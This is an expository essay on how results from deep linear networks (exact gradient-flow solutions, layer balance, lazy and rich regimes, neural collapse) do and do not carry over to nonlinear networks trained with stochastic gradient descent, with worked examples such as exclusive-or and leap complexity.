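# How far results from linear networks carry over to nonlinear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent

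## Deep linear networks and the solution of their training

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network without activation functions, the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between their layers. It can represent only linear maps, so it is not used for tasks such as recognising images or writing text. Theorists study it because its training resembles that of ordinary networks in many ways and, in favourable cases, can be solved exactly, giving a formula for the network's state at every moment. Ordinary networks have no such formula. How far the linear formulas apply to them depends on the activation functions and on the theory's other simplifications, which usually include ignoring the randomness of the training algorithm and treating its steps as infinitesimally small.

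### Networks and their training

A layered network turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers in stages. Each stage multiplies by a weight matrix, a table of adjustable numbers, so that every new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones. A network with one hidden layer first computes the sums W₁x, then applies an activation function φ to each sum separately, then multiplies by a second matrix:

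ŷ = W₂ φ(W₁x)

The entries of φ(W₁x) are the hidden units, or hidden features. Two common choices of φ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. L is the number of weight matrices, here two.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs ŷ come close to the targets y in a set of examples. The squared loss measures the remaining error as half the average squared distance between y and ŷ. Gradient descent takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

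new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss)

where η is the learning rate. Computing that derivative over all the data is expensive, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a random batch of B examples. The estimate is right on average and wrong at any particular step. Theorists usually go the other way, to gradient flow: they use all the data at every step and let η shrink toward zero while the number of steps grows in proportion. The weights then follow a smooth curve whose speed is minus the derivative of the loss. One unit of time t corresponds to 1/η steps, so at η = 0.01 the time t = 1.33 arrives after 133 steps.

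### Taking out the activations

Without φ, the network is ŷ = W₂W₁x, or ŷ = W_L···W₂W₁x with L layers. The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network compute any new functions. They do change training, because the output is linear in x but not in the weights.

The loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) even for a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let the network compute ŷ = abx, and let the target be y = sx with the average of x² equal to 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², a polynomial of degree four in the weights. For s = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives ½. If the loss were convex, the halfway point would also have zero loss. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives the general argument. When all the weights are zero, the gradient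 is zero too, so in a convex problem the zero map would be the best possible one, which it almost never is. Training would never move if it started exactly at zero, and it moves slowly at first when it starts nearby. Most of what follows comes from this slow start.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the known results on the squared-loss landscape when the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. There are infinitely many best solutions (for example, doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged). Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum, so there are no other local minima. At a saddle, the network has fitted some pieces of the target map and left the others at zero.

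The singular value decomposition makes "pieces" precise. It writes any matrix M as a sum

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a number s ≥ 0, and sends the result out along a direction u. The input directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Each pair of directions is a mode, and s is its target strength. Consider the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) to (1, −1). So it has a "sum" mode of strength 3 and a "difference" mode of strength 1.

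### The exact solution for two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the solution that most later work builds on. It starts from whitened inputs: every input coordinate has an average square of 1, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The best linear map is then simply M, the average of yxᵀ over the data, and the loss equals half the sum of the squared entries of M − W₂W₁, plus a constant. Gradient flow becomes

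dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Each layer's rate of change has the other layer as a factor, so the larger one layer is, the faster the other changes. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle.

As written, every weight interacts with every other. The first step is a change of basis: describe inputs by their components along the directions v, and outputs by their components along the directions u. The target becomes a diagonal matrix with the strengths s on the diagonal, and because rotations preserve lengths, the equations keep their form. For mode i, let aᵢ be the list of weights leading from input direction vᵢ into the hidden units, and bᵢ the list leading from the hidden units to output direction uᵢ. Then

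daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ, summed over all j other than i,

and the equation for bᵢ is the same with the letters exchanged. The first term is cooperative. It turns aᵢ and bᵢ toward each other and lengthens them until their product reaches sᵢ. The sum is competitive, and suppresses leakage from input mode i into output mode j.

The competition is what makes the general problem hard, and the second step is to choose a start that avoids it. Give each mode its own direction in the space of hidden units, perpendicular to the directions of all other modes, and let aᵢ and bᵢ both point along it. Every cross term aᵢ·bⱼ is then zero, and the equations keep it at zero for good. With this aligned start each mode evolves as if it were alone, and two numbers describe it, the lengths a and b:

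da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the one-hidden-unit network from above, once per mode.

The last step follows the product w = ab, the strength learned so far. By the product rule, dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w). If a and b start equal they stay equal, a² + b² is 2w, and

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of population growth: increase in proportion to w while w is small, then saturation at s. To solve it, take the ratio w/(s − w). Its logarithm has derivative 2s, a constant, so the ratio grows exponentially. Starting from w₀,

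w(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/w₀)

and the mode reaches half its target when the ratio equals 1, at

t = ln(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s)

A linear model with a single weight matrix, ŷ = Wx, has no feedback. Each of its modes obeys dw/dt = s − w and approaches s along the curve s − (s − w₀)e^(−t). If w₀ is small, the mode reaches half of s at about t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever the value of s.

### A worked example

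Suppose the target map has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that its modes have strengths 3 and 1, and both modes start at w₀ = 0.001. In the two-layer network the strong mode is half learned at t = ln(2999)/6 = 1.33 and the weak mode at t = ln(999)/2 = 3.45. In the one-layer model both are half learned at t = 0.69.

| Time t | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, s = 3 | One layer, s = 1 |
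|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 0.99 |

The loss of the two-layer network starts near 5, which is ½(3² + 1²). By t = 1.70 the strong mode has reached 90% of its target and the loss has dropped to about 0.52. Over the next 0.65 units of time the loss falls only to 0.41, because the strong mode is nearly learned and the weak one is still below a tenth of its target. On this plateau, training is passing near a saddle point where the strong mode is fully learned, the weak one is zero, and the loss is exactly 0.5. This pattern, in which the loss plateaus near saddles and drops quickly between them as the network learns one component, is called stepwise learning or saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

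Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct because they delay each mode's rise without slowing it. With w₀ = 0.000001, the half-learning times increase to 2.49 and 6.91, but the rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes exactly as long as before, 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one.

The order of learning also makes some entries of the map temporarily overshoot their correct values. At t = 2 the two-layer network has learned nearly all of the sum mode and almost none of the difference mode, so its four entries are all close to 1.5. The off-diagonal entries, whose correct value is 1, climb to about 1.45 and then come back down. In the one-layer model they rise to 1 and never pass it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this effect to model how children acquire concepts. In one of its examples,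 a linear network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The network learns the broad distinction first, so its prediction that the salmon can fly rises for a while, then falls as the network learns the bird-fish mode. The paper's shallow network, which has one weight matrix, never makes this kind of temporary error.

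### Balance, and the lazy and rich regimes

The derivation took a and b to be equal. If they are not, the equations for da/dt and db/dt show that a² and b² change at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab), so the difference a² − b² stays at its initial value forever. The same law holds for whole matrices. Multiply the equation for W₁ on the right by W₁ᵀ, and the equation for W₂ on the left by W₂ᵀ. The right-hand sides are now identical, and adding each equation to its own transpose gives

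d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt

so W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is constant. The argument needs neither the squared loss nor whitened inputs, and Cohen and Razin prove it for any depth. It supplies many conserved numbers at once, up to 5,050 for a hidden layer of 100 units by the count in Wendin and Altafini.

Two neighbouring layers are balanced when the constant is zero. Layers with small starting weights are nearly balanced, because the constant is then the difference of two small matrices, and it doesn't change as the weights grow. If the weights start at a = 0.04 and b = 0.025, their squares differ by about 0.001, and they still do when both weights are near 3. The law holds for gradient flow in linear networks. Finite steps and minibatch noise break it, and with activation functions at most a weaker version holds.

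Imbalance matters because it changes the shape of the learning curve. Write c for the constant a² − b². Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4w², the equation for the learned strength becomes

dw/dt = √(c² + 4w²) (s − w)

With c = 0 this is the logistic equation. When c is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and the mode approaches its target exponentially, as in a one-layer model running |c| times faster. For c = 10, both modes of the worked example are half learned at about t = 0.07, with no plateau and neither mode learned first. The length a of the larger layer grows by only 4% while the strong mode is learned. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the matrix version exactly for whitened inputs and an imbalance that is the same in every hidden direction. It proves that the learning curves have the same two limits, sigmoidal as the imbalance goes to zero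 and exponential as it grows without bound.

These limits are examples of the lazy and rich regimes, a distinction that applies to all neural networks. In the lazy regime, the hidden features barely move from their initial values and training mostly finds a good way to combine them, while in the rich regime the features change substantially. Imbalance between the layers can lead to lazy learning. Dominé and colleagues found that when the second layer is the large one, the small first layer still takes on the structure of the task, but it contributes so little that the network learns like a lazy one. With activation functions, the two layers are no longer interchangeable, and it matters which one learns.

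Another approach is to start with weights that are large compared with the change the target requires. Nam and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network of p hidden units. Each unit has two weights, aᵢ and bᵢ, initially set to +1 or −1 at random, and the output is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ divided by √p. With 10,000 units, raising the output by 1 requires the sum to rise by 100, or 0.01 per unit. Each weight only has to move by about half of one percent to achieve this, so the network can reach the correct output without a noticeable change in any unit.

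Very wide networks with activation functions behave in roughly the same way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain that the outcome depends on how the output is scaled. Wide networks with the usual starting weights become lazy, and shrinking the final layer further, in proportion to one over the width, keeps them rich. The effect also appears in narrower networks. The paper reproduces an experiment in which a ReLU network of 200 units learns to imitate a network of three units. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its hidden weights grow and gather around the three correct directions. When the output is multiplied by 30, the loss falls but the hidden weights barely move.

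### Linear and linearized networks

"Linear" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse because both kinds of model have exact solutions under gradient flow. A deep linear network is linear in the data. A linearized network is linear in the weights. To get one, take any network f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its weights, and replace it with its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

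f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (gradient of f at θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Linearizing f = a·tanh(bx) in its parameters gives a function that is linear in a and b but still nonlinear in x. Training this function is ordinary linear regression on fixed features, which are the derivatives of f with respect to a and b at initialization. The neural tangent kernel governs this training and measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their gradients. A network is called lazy if it stays close to its linearized version throughout training and rich if it does not. Simon and colleagues identify the lack of feature learning as the main defect of linearized models.

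A linearized network behaves differently from a deep linear network, as the two-layer network of the worked example shows. Linearized at its starting point, a = b = √0.001, it obeys dw/dt = 0.002(s − w) and reaches half of either target at about t = 346. The original network reached half of its two targets at t = 1.33 and t = 3.45. Linearizing removes the feedback between layers, so learning no longer accelerates and the modes are no longer learned in order. A theorem about linearized networks may therefore be false for deep linear networks, and vice versa.

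### What the solution assumes

The logistic formula rests on the following conditions.

- The network has no activation functions. It has two weight matrices, and enough hidden units to give every mode its own direction. With fewer units, it ends up with only the strongest modes, one per unit.
- The inputs are whitened.
- The loss is the squared loss.
- The starting weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the modes of the target. They are also small, although the formula itself holds for any positive w₀; smallness is what produces the delay and the steps.
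- The steps are infinitely small.
- There is no noise: every step uses all the data, and the gradient is exact.

Assuming alignment is fairly harmless when the starting weights are small, although it looks like the most artificial assumption on the list because nobody knows the target's modes before training. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights and found the formula a reasonable approximation, with some delay while the modes competed. Near zero, the product W₂W₁ is negligible, leaving a linear system in which the part of the weights along each mode grows like e^(st), while parts that play no role in the target do not grow. The weights therefore turn toward the target's directions while they are still tiny. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) uses the same linearization at zero to cover unaligned starts.

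Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved this in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. They initialize one layer at zero and the other at a small random matrix with perpendicular columns. As the initialization scale ρ shrinks, training separates into two stages. In the first, whose duration does not depend on ρ, the directions line up and the loss stays flat. In the second, the modes emerge from strongest to weakest. A mode of strength s emerges at about t = ln(1/ρ)/(2s), which is the leading term of the logistic formula with ρ in place of w₀. This initialization requires no knowledge of the target, but it is still special because its imbalance is the same in every hidden direction.

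The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to drop. Saxe and colleagues could allow unequal variances if the main axes of the inputs coincide with the input directions of the target's modes, because the modes then still separate. In general they do not coincide, and closed formulas are rare. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) works out a case with a single output and one input direction of unusually high variance. In the paper's simulation, that direction has 21 times the variance of the others, and the target lies at about 73 degrees to it. Early learning is driven by the correlation between inputs and outputs, which points only 9 degrees away from the high-variance direction. The network first learns along this correlation, with the familiar plateau and drop in the loss, and then turns toward the true target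 during a second, smoother decline. With whitened inputs, the second phase would not occur. The number of phases in a loss curve is therefore not a reliable count of modes, since a network can show two phases when its target has only one mode.

Saxe and colleagues made an initial comparison with a nonlinear network on one task with 32 orthogonal inputs. A tanh network followed curves much like those of the linear networks, but they warned that the similarity was probably specific to the problem. Their derivation had no noise because their learning rule sums over all the examples at every step, and they needed a small learning rate only to approximate the separate steps with a smooth curve. In their 2018 paper, they start from SGD, with updates on one example at a time. They assume a learning rate so small that many examples go by before the weights change appreciably, and replace the individual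 updates with their average over a full pass through the data. The differences between examples then cancel, and the separate steps become a smooth curve.

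## What it means for a result to carry over

Saxe and colleagues found that a tanh network resembled their linear ones. This resemblance could mean several things, because a nonlinear network can agree with a linear result to four degrees.

- Exact transfer: the same equations hold. A ReLU unit whose input sum stays positive on every example is a linear unit, and trains like one.
- Transfer up to constants: the same law holds with other numbers in it. If one ReLU unit learns the target s·max(0, x) from inputs spread evenly around zero, only the positive inputs produce a gradient, and the learned strength obeys dw/dt = w(s − w), the logistic equation at half speed.
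- Qualitative transfer: the pattern holds but the formula doesn't. Networks with activations often learn simple functions before complicated ones, much as linear networks learn strong modes before weak ones.
- Failure: the result is false. In the aligned linear network any positive w₀, however small, grows to s, while a ReLU unit whose input sum is negative on every example gets no gradient and never learns.

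How closely a result carries over depends on the quantity being measured as well as the network. The ReLU unit that learns at half speed still reaches a final strength of exactly s, so the result for final strength carries over exactly, but the result for half-learning time carries over only up to a factor of two.

### The argument and its missing premise

People who explain ordinary networks by linear ones usually argue like this:

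1. Nonlinear networks show some phenomenon.
2. Deep linear networks show it too.
3. In deep linear networks, a known mechanism produces it.
4. Therefore the same mechanism produces it in nonlinear networks.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because different mechanisms can make two systems behave the same way. For example, a deep linear network that starts from small weights produces a loss curve that runs flat and then drops. Cutting the learning rate halfway through training can produce the same kind of curve in an ordinary network trained with SGD, but nobody would explain that drop by a saddle point, as they would in the linear network. The argument also needs the premise that the mechanism found in the linear network operates in the nonlinear one and is strong enough there to produce the phenomenon.

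Without that premise, we can conclude only that activations are not necessary for a phenomenon that appears in a network without them. They may still cause it in networks that have them.

One way to support the missing premise is to measure the mechanism's intermediate steps in the nonlinear network, for instance whether neighbouring layers are balanced. Another is to intervene on the supposed cause. The logistic formula predicts how much shrinking the starting weights delays each mode, and an experimenter can test this in a ReLU network. A longer delay alone is modest evidence, since other mechanisms could also cause it, but few of them would lengthen it by the predicted amount. A theorem that covers the nonlinear network would be better still, provided its assumptions hold in practice.

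### The case for linear models first

Nam and colleagues ask researchers to study the dynamics of layered structure "until its limits are fully explored" before turning to activation functions. They do so partly because linear models can be solved. They also think linear models help identify causes, because if layers alone reproduce a phenomenon, there is less need to look for its origin in the dataset or the activations.

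Grokking is a good example of a linear result carrying over. A network that groks fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Researchers first saw this on small arithmetic tasks and suspected that the tasks were responsible. On the linear account, the network starts in the lazy regime because its weights are too large relative to the target, and it generalizes when it finally enters the rich regime. Making the weights smaller relative to the target should therefore shorten the delay. Nam and colleagues trained a four-layer tanh network on 1,000 handwritten digits, with starting weights five times the usual size, and got the delay. They then tried four ways of reducing the relative size of the weights: enlarging the targets, or shrinking the inputs, the starting weights or the output. The network generalized sooner. Training used minibatches and Adam, an optimizer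 that rescales the step for each weight, so the prediction held without several of the theory's assumptions. The theory predicted only the direction of the effect, so the transfer is qualitative. Their paper also cites a numerical success, in which a linear model tracked when a ReLU network would suddenly acquire new skills.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator, an idealized spring that physicists use to build intuition about far more complicated systems. They say researchers can use solvable models to learn which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. This claim is weaker than the one in the four-step argument.

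The harmonic oscillator is widely useful in physics because almost any smooth force is nearly proportional to displacement close to a stable resting point, and the error shrinks as the motion gets smaller. Tanh networks have a similar property. The value of tanh(z) differs from z by 0.3% at z = 0.1 and by 24% at z = 1, so a network with small weights is nearly linear at first and becomes less so as it learns. This argument doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because max(0, z) has the same kink at zero however small z is, so comparing them to linear networks needs a different justification. Nam and colleagues list treating activations as a small correction to a linear model among their open research directions.

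An ordinary network is nonlinear in both its weights and its data, whereas a deep linear network is nonlinear only in its weights and a linearized network only in its data. Theorists have solved special cases with both kinds of nonlinearity, including networks with quadratic activations, targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, and some models of attention. But Simon and colleagues write that "no unified framework has emerged", and they list finding one as the first of their paper's ten open directions.

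### Objections and replies

Some phenomena may depend on nonlinear activations. Nam and colleagues grant this, but reply that linear models have explained enough surprising phenomena that their limits remain unexplored. That is a fair argument for studying linear models first, but it doesn't show that any particular result carries over to nonlinear networks.

The paper's appendix describes a case where the result carries over poorly. In a linear network with equally many inputs and outputs, a large imbalance between layers makes learning lazy, whichever layer has the larger weights. In a network with nonlinear activations, larger weights in the later layers can instead push learning into the early layers, where it changes the features. The paper cites an experiment on a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. Shrinking the initial values of the vectors that represent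 input symbols, which make up under 6% of the parameters, made grokking much faster. The relative size of the layers' weights matters in both kinds of network, but the linear theory wrongly predicts its effect at one end of the range.

A second objection is that this kind of theory has mostly "retrodicted" known phenomena and has had little practical use. It comes from *Quick paper review*, a LessWrong post about the paper by Simon and colleagues. The objection matters for the argument from linear networks because a theorist who already knows the phenomenon can keep trying simple models until one shows it. The first three premises are then easy to satisfy, and the match is weak evidence about mechanism. The reviewer makes an exception for rules that let engineers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, but adds that experiments or simple toy models, such as a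 multilayer linear network, could also have produced these rules.

Simon and colleagues already accept that current theory covers very primitive objects compared with large language models. In the near term, they hope for "local theories" of parts of the system, such as how learning rates scale. If that is the aim, researchers have to determine separately for each result whether it carries over to nonlinear networks.

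### A test case: neural collapse

Neural collapse is a regularity in trained classifiers that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. The last-layer features, meaning the numbers that enter the final weight matrix, become nearly the same for all examples of a class. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, which are 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.

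Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, derived this pattern from a two-layer linear model. Suppose there are C classes with N examples each. A real network computes the features of example i as hᵢ = h(xᵢ; θ), where θ stands for all the weights below the final matrix W. Mixon and colleagues drop the function h and let training adjust every hᵢ directly, as if it were a weight. The output is Whᵢ + β, with β an adjustable offset, and the target yᵢ has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − Whᵢ − β for the remaining error. Gradient flow on half the summed squared error gives

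dhᵢ/dt = Wᵀrᵢ, dW/dt = Σ rᵢhᵢᵀ, summed over all examples.

This model is equivalent to a deep linear network in which each example's input is a different one-hot vector and the features are the first weight matrix.

Clustering now takes one line. Two examples of the same class have the same target, so their errors differ only through their features, and

d(hᵢ − hⱼ)/dt = −WᵀW(hᵢ − hⱼ).

The difference between features within a class shrinks in the directions that W acts on and stays constant in those that W sends to zero. The class means, however, grow. The offset soon settles at 1/C, and while the weights are small, the part of the features that matches the final weights grows like e^(√N t). If training starts close to zero, the differences within a class become negligible compared with the distances between classes.

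Once the offset has removed the average, the target has C − 1 modes, all of strength √N. Each follows the logistic equation dw/dt = 2w(√N − w), so all of them end equally strong, which gives the class means equal lengths and equal angles. Mixon and colleagues proved the last stage for initializations where features and weights already match. For other small initializations, they proved the initial growth in a simplified version of the equations and simulated the rest. With three classes of three examples each and 15 feature dimensions, smaller starting weights brought gradient descent closer to perfect collapse.

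Nam and colleagues give a shorter, informal derivation based on balance. In a balanced two-layer linear network that fits its labels, the first layer can send features only into the C directions that the second layer uses, and the features collapse there. They write that "we can expect" the same tendency to hold approximately with nonlinear activations, since practical networks often start from small weights and can fit the training set without using all their layers. The argument needs this premise to carry over to nonlinear networks, but they do not derive it.

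### Where the nonlinear layers went

Mixon and colleagues begin their derivation by replacing h(xᵢ; θ) with hᵢ, which removes the nonlinear layers and relies on two assumptions. Everything they prove after that is about linear networks.

The free-features model assumes that the lower layers can produce any features, which a network's linear counterpart often cannot do. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with 1 and 3 in class A and 2 in class B. In a linear network, the features of 2 lie halfway between those of 1 and 3, so if class A collapses to a point, class B lands on the same point. Collapsing the two classes to different points requires nonlinear activations, so the model assumes an ability that, on such data, only nonlinear layers provide.

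The replacement also assumes that each example's features move independently. In a real network they share the weights θ, and the chain rule gives

dhᵢ/dt = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) Wᵀrⱼ

where K is the neural tangent kernel of the layers below W, here a matrix for each pair of examples. The free-features model sets K to the identity when i = j and to zero otherwise. In a trained network, two similar-looking images from different classes may pull each other's features along, and then the one-line proof of clustering no longer works.

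*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) acknowledges that "peeling off" the lower layers might oversimplify the problem. The usual defence, given in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), is that large networks collapse even when trained on random labels, whatever the inputs. This is good evidence that real networks can reach the required features, but much weaker evidence about how they reach them.

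A linear version of the model also makes a false prediction about depth. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, added a second weight matrix between the free features and the output. They proved that both levels of features collapse together in this model's best solutions under a penalty on large weights and features. But in a ResNet18 image classifier that they trained on handwritten digits, the variation within classes fell gradually from layer to layer, and only the deepest features showed the full structure of collapse. When they put a ReLU between the model's two matrices, the two levels no longer collapsed together, and the model's curves looked more like the ResNet's. The linear result therefore holds only for the last layer, because the linear model leaves out the activation.

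Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) propose a rival mechanism in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*. They object that the free-features model discards the training data and most of the network. They built networks one layer at a time. At each layer they fitted a simple predictor, found the directions to which its output was most sensitive, stretched the data along those directions, and applied a random layer with an activation. After 18 layers, images from two standard datasets had collapsed by class. The stretching produced all the clustering, and the random layers slightly reversed it. No two layers were trained together, so feedback between layers cannot have caused the collapse. Collapse by itself is therefore poor evidence for the linear mechanism. In ordinary networks trained from small weights, the same researchers found that the weight matrices,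 rather than the activations, produced most of the clustering, which is consistent with either mechanism.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the data and the nonlinear layers and requires only that the network end in at least two linear layers. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, balances those linear layers. Under gradient flow with decay rate λ, the imbalance that would otherwise be conserved fades as e^(−2λt). Balance confines the features entering the final matrix to the directions that matrix uses. If the network also fits its labels, the features of examples in the same class must nearly coincide. This proves what Nam and colleagues argued informally, for networks that include nonlinear layers.

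The proof for gradient descent needs a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, a special initialization, and smooth activations whose slope is never zero, which excludes ReLU. Proving that the angles are equal takes further conditions. But Jacot and colleagues also measured balance in trained networks, including ResNets, and found it in the final linear layers. As they made the nonlinear part deeper, its later layers also became more balanced and closer to linear. They measured the mechanism directly, but in networks with an extra linear layer that standard classifiers lack.

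For standard designs, the free-features model now has a different justification. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that as these two kinds of network get deeper, their best solutions under a weight penalty approach those of a free-features model. In the paper's experiments on images, deeper networks showed more neural collapse, as the theorem predicts. With enough nonlinear layers, assuming that the network can produce any features therefore barely changes the best solutions. The theorem does not cover the path of training, and the paper reports the criticism that free features move differently from the features of a network trained as a whole.

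## What activations add: new functions, hidden targets and bad minima

Neural collapse can require features that a linear network cannot produce. Removing the activations also limits the functions the network can compute, removes the training signal for many targets, and eliminates bad local minima, where training can stop even though better weights exist.

### Exclusive-or

The standard example of a function that needs activations is exclusive-or. It has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The target is the product of the inputs, y = x₁x₂, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ.

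With whitened inputs, the training of a linear network depends on the targets only through the correlation M = E[yxᵀ], where E is the average over the data. Here yx₁ = x₁²x₂ = x₂, which averages to zero, and yx₂ likewise averages to zero. So M = 0, and the target map has no modes. If the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its loss is ½(1 + w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest when the network outputs zero for every input.

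Adding layers does not help a linear network learn exclusive-or. In a two-layer linear network, the logistic equation with s = 0 becomes dw/dt = −2w², with the solution w = w₀/(1 + 2w₀t). So w decays slowly from its initial value toward zero, and more layers change only the speed of the decay. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) restates the known result that the second-order statistics of the data (averages of products of two numbers) determine the best map of a deep linear network under squared loss. Given enough data, the network would therefore train in exactly the same way if coin flips replaced the exclusive-or targets.

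Two ReLU units are enough to fit the target:

ŷ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

Together the units compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ. The −1 is a bias, a constant that training can adjust. (Four units can fit exclusive-or without it, but no two-layer ReLU network without biases can fit the three-input product x₁x₂x₃.)

A network that can represent a function may still fail to find it, so it is worth seeing where the training signal comes from. Take one hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, in a network whose output is still close to zero. Gradient flow gives

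dw/dt = a · E[y φ′(w·x) x]

Without an activation, φ′ is 1 everywhere, and the contributions yx of the four inputs cancel, so the average is E[yx] = 0. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 on the inputs that activate the unit and 0 on the rest. If w₁ > w₂ > 0, only (1, 1) and (1, −1) activate it. Their contributions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which don't cancel, and dividing their sum by four gives (0, ½). If a is positive, w₂ grows and the unit turns toward (1, 1), the direction of one of the units in the solution above. If a is negative, the unit turns toward (1, −1), which is also useful.

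### How long hidden targets take

In practice the relevant inputs are usually hidden among many irrelevant ones. Suppose there are d inputs and the target is still x₁x₂. For a smooth activation and a unit with bias b, we can expand

φ′(b + w·x) = φ′(b) + φ″(b)(w·x) + …

The first term multiplies E[yx], which is all a linear network has to learn from. The second contributes φ″(b)(w₂, w₁) to the first two entries of the gradient. This contribution is nonzero but proportional to the starting weights, which are typically about 1/√d. If the target is a product of k inputs, the first nonzero term contains k − 1 starting weights, so the signal has size d^(−(k−1)/2). With d = 100 inputs, the size is 1 for a single input, 0.1 for a product of two and 0.001 for a product of four.

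For normally distributed inputs and a target that depends on a single direction u, so that y = g(u·x), theorists measure the weakness of the signal by the information exponent. This is the lowest degree, counting from 1, that appears when g is written as a sum of the Hermite polynomials He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is standard normal. A deep linear network can learn part of the target exactly when the information exponent is 1. The exponent is 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z. It is 1 for g(z) = z³, because z³ equals He₃(z) + 3z, and a linear network could learn the 3z.

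Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this idea to targets that depend on several inputs. Any function of ±1 inputs is a sum of products of distinct inputs. If these products are put in some order, the jump at each product is the number of its inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap complexity of the target is the largest jump in the order that makes the largest jump as small as possible. For normally distributed inputs, each new variable counts as many times as its degree, and the leap complexity of a target that depends on a single direction equals its information exponent.

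Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step learns a target of leap k in about d^(k−1) steps, or about d steps if k is 1, up to logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | SGD steps, up to logarithms | What a linear network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | d | everything |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | d | nothing |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | nothing |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | nothing |
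| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d | x₁ only |

Targets with no linear signal vary widely in how hard they are for a nonlinear network to learn. Exclusive-or takes about as long to learn as a target that a linear network can learn, while the product of four inputs takes far longer. Adding x₁x₂ to that product makes the target much easier, because once the network has found the first two inputs, it only has to find two more.

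The target in the last row is called a staircase. Linearized networks also do badly on it, but for a different reason. As kernel methods, they need at least on the order of d⁴ examples or features for any target of degree 4, even if it contains easier terms. A network that learns features can use x₁ to find x₂, and so on through the higher-degree terms.

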